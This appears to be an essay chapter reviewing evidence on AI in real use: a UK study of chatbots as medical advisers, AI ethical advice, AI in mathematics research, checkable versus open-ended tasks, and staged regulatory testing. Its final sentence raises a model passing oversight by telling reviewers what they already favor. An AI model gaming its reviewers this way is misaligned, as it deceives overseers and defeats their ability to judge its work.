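Epoch AI's models worked alone, but most people use a model as an adviser, so the result depends on what they tell it and what they do with its reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each one, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly gave each participant GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no assigned chatbot. This last group, the controls, could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Everyone then chose a course of action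 and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
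| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the best course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the best course of action about as often as people with a chatbot, and they were better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with a chatbot named one, about 47% of the control group did.

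Participants' final answers often left out conditions that the models could identify. On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with participants. Fewer than 35% of participants included one in their answer. The drop between the conversations and the participants' answers was therefore larger than the drop between the whole-scenario tests and the conversations.

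Some of the loss before that point came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the opening message left out important information in 16. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest other causes.

The models made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and gave the Australian emergency number.

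Even when the models made a good suggestion, participants had trouble recognizing it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed this problem. Bean and colleagues matched exam questions to their scenarios and found that the models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. They also replaced the participants with AI models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results only weakly predicted which conversations would go badly for people. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore be too confident when it released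 it.

Medical training may not solve the problem either. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only slightly. In both, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help. This complicates the case for relying on AI, because sometimes the person limits the result, and a system acting alone might do better than one that advises.

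According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers concluded that current models are not ready for direct patient care. That follows for the 2024 models they tested, but newer ones could do much better. A model that asks about missing symptoms should lose less information at the start, and one that ends with a single clear recommendation might help people who can't tell which of three suggestions to believe. Exam scores wouldn't necessarily reflect either improvement, so testing for them requires repeating the experiment with people.

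The participants were also acting out scenarios, not seeking help for themselves. Someone with a real headache knows where it hurts and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened or confused. Bean and colleagues measured what people said they would do in a made-up case rather than what they did in a real one, though this is still closer to actual behavior than a rating of the chatbot would be.

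### What does ethical advice do to people's choices?

Most studies of AI ethical advice measure stated preferences, which are even further from conduct. Readers of GPT-4's replies said which advice they found more useful, and most people in two other surveys said they wanted a human to answer their own questions. Advice could also change what someone judges to be right, what they do, and how things turn out for the people involved, but none of these has to follow from the others. For example, a man may like a chatbot's advice to apologize to his sister and agree that he should, but still not do it.

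The live experiment with a malaria charity, described earlier, comes closest to measuring conduct, because participants had to commit part of a possible prize. ChatGPT was easily the highest-rated adviser, but its advice had no detectable effect on donations.

Even a clear change in donations would not have shown that the advice was good. A utilitarian might count a larger gift as an improvement, but someone with unpaid rent may have good reason to keep the money. Bean and colleagues could score a course of action against three doctors' unanimous choice, but a study of ethical advice has to define in advance which changes in behavior would count as better, and people who disagree about the ethics may also disagree about that definition.

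Hospitals are a promising place to look, because many offer clinical ethics consultation. An ethicist or a committee helps patients, families and staff with hard decisions, such as whether to continue treating a father who can no longer refuse treatment. The consultant can read his medical record, talk to a daughter who disagrees with her brothers, and learn that they disagree because someone misunderstood the prognosis. Consultants do much of their work before a case resembles a dilemma described in a letter to a newspaper.

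The comparisons with newspaper columnists and the rubric tests of models' moral reasoning don't test an ethics consultant's work. None of these studies followed the people who asked for advice to see what they decided or how it turned out, so even high scores don't show whether AI leads to better or worse outcomes than a consultant.

A trial could randomly assign willing families to a consultant, a chatbot or both, with a doctor on hand to catch any dangerous mistake by the chatbot. Six months later, the researchers could ask whether the family had understood its options, whether it had missed a fact that would have changed the decision, and whether its members still stood by that decision. Regret is an imperfect measure because a sound decision can turn out badly, but it is easier to agree on whether a family missed a fact. If 70% of families in one group understood their options and 80%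 in another, a trial would need about 290 families per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Bean and colleagues' results give a reason to run such a trial before assuming that good replies lead to good decisions. A chatbot may mention that reporting tax fraud could put the brother's employees out of work, but the woman who asked might overlook that point, just as participants overlooked correct diagnoses. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes replacing care and moral judgment with chatbots as a problem in itself, in addition to the loss of skill that can come from relying on them. A study of one decision at a time would not detect whether people get worse at working through moral problems because they always ask a chatbot.

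### The parts of mathematics that aren't proofs

Mathematics has a kind of evidence about real outcomes that ethics lacks, because a correct proof of an open problem is itself a research result. But mathematicians also have to choose questions worth answering, invent concepts that make them manageable, and explain the answers so that others can use them.

Factoring provides a standard example of a new concept. Every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order. This fails for numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. For example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Kummer and Richard Dedekind restored unique factorization by factoring a new kind of object, now called an ideal, instead of the numbers themselves.

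An examiner can ask a model to prove that ideals factor in only one way. Testing whether the model would have thought of ideals is much harder, because nothing in the original problem mentions them and most new definitions turn out not to be useful. First Proof covers only proving, so its results don't measure whether a model can come up with useful new definitions.

The AI proofs of open problems give little evidence of how well models choose questions, because people chose nearly all of the problems. It would be much better evidence if a model picked a neglected question and, by answering it, persuaded mathematicians that it mattered.

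The record is more favorable on inventing concepts. The chain of theta lifts that Claude suggested for the Riemann proof looks like at least a step toward inventing one, though Claude had a definite goal and a leading number theorist had picked the approach. Mathematicians will know how valuable the idea is when they see what else they can prove with it.

Models seem weakest at explanation, judging by the complaints of First Proof's referees and the length of the Riemann proof. For now, mathematicians can rely on models far more for true statements than for an understanding of why those statements are true.

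With this division of labor, a mathematician with a good question and a model that can prove theorems might finish in a week what once took a year. But the human parts of the work would also become scarcer. A department that replaced its mathematicians because models prove theorems better would lose the people who decide which theorems to prove.

### Tasks that are easy to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to verify, but they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. The results in mathematics and office work fit this argument. Lean can check a proof in minutes or hours, but no program can check whether a research report has found the important point.

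Their main evidence is a pair of tests similar to First Proof. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The original papers' authors graded the two papers the agents wrote and rejected both.

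NeurIPS reviewers also reject most papers by people, so the lack of progress is stronger evidence than the rejections. Still, two papers make a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may undervalue an approach unlike their own. The same group found more success with a practical task in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), where an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to intervene once because the agent forgot where it had stored some login details. The task was long and untidy, but Apple's acceptance of the app provided a clear test of success.

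Another test shows that a task can be easy to check and still hard to do. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Success is easy to measure by training a model with the new method and seeing how much it improves. The best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. The difficulty may therefore lie less in checking the final result than in having to try many ideas when each trial is slow and expensive.

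The results above show a gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, but showing that the gap is growing is harder because it requires repeated measurements of both. Suppose models improve from 50% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 20% to 40% on open-ended ones. The gap would grow from 30 points to 50, even though the score on open-ended tasks doubled. After that, models could gain at most ten more points on checkable tasks, so the gap would probably shrink if they kept improving on open-ended ones.

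The gap may already be shrinking. The best evidence is that Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on tasks from Epoch AI's work than Fable 5.1 did the month before. Those tasks include research design and graphics, which no program can grade. But the comparison assumes that the tasks and grading stayed much the same, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed no such gain. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 planned experiments more efficiently than recruited experts. This is also evidence against a wide gap, but it is weaker because the tasks had clear scores.

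The Riemann proof fits the argument less well than it first appears to. Alpöge and Claude could use Lean to confirm each finished step, but not to predict which strategy would lead to a proof, so much of the search was open-ended even though the result was checkable. Alpöge guided some of that search himself.

Some experienced users already see good judgment in the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for a blog post. Its first attempt was a video that he found creative and clever. He calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out most jobs, since using a computer is only one part of them. One user's reaction to a video is much weaker evidence than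 graded work, but it suggests that models can sometimes do well on open-ended tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organizations to limit the pace of change more than the models' abilities do. This claim would hold even if models became excellent at open-ended work. AI may find promising drugs quickly, for example, but a clinical trial still takes years. They see this as a reason to look for faster and better ways of testing rather than leave the rules as they are.

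### Testing reliance in stages

A regulator could test an AI system in use by loosening supervision in stages. Suppose a state let one prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, on these terms:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterward |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

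The state could also restrict the AI to a short list of creams, which would limit the harm from mistakes while officials learned how often it makes them. The system would be used by real patients, who leave things out and misunderstand questions, so the scheme could reveal the kind of failure that Bean and colleagues found and that did not show up in exams.

The number of patients determines which problems the physicians are likely to see. If the AI made a serious error with 3% of patients, there would be a 95% chance of at least one among the first 100. At a 1% error rate, the chance would be 63%, so seeing no errors in those 100 patients would be only modestly reassuring. After 500 patients, the chance at that rate would be above 99%, but an error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have only a 39% chance of having appeared. These figures assume that physicians recognize every error,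 which is optimistic when they see the AI's choice before making their own.

A physician's approval also shows that a prescription looked reasonable, not that the patient's skin got better. To measure improvement, the state would need to follow patients and compare them with similar people who saw a doctor. Good results with acne creams would be weak evidence about drugs with dangerous side effects, which would need their own trial.

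A hospital could introduce an AI ethics adviser in the same way. Ethicists would approve its first replies, then review later ones after the fact, and the hospital would not use it for decisions about ending treatment until it had a record on easier questions. The reviewers could reliably catch a reply that broke the law or missed an obvious fact. But when they simply disagreed with a reply, the hospital would have to decide whether to count that as an error. A model could also pass every stage by giving the advice its reviewers already favored.
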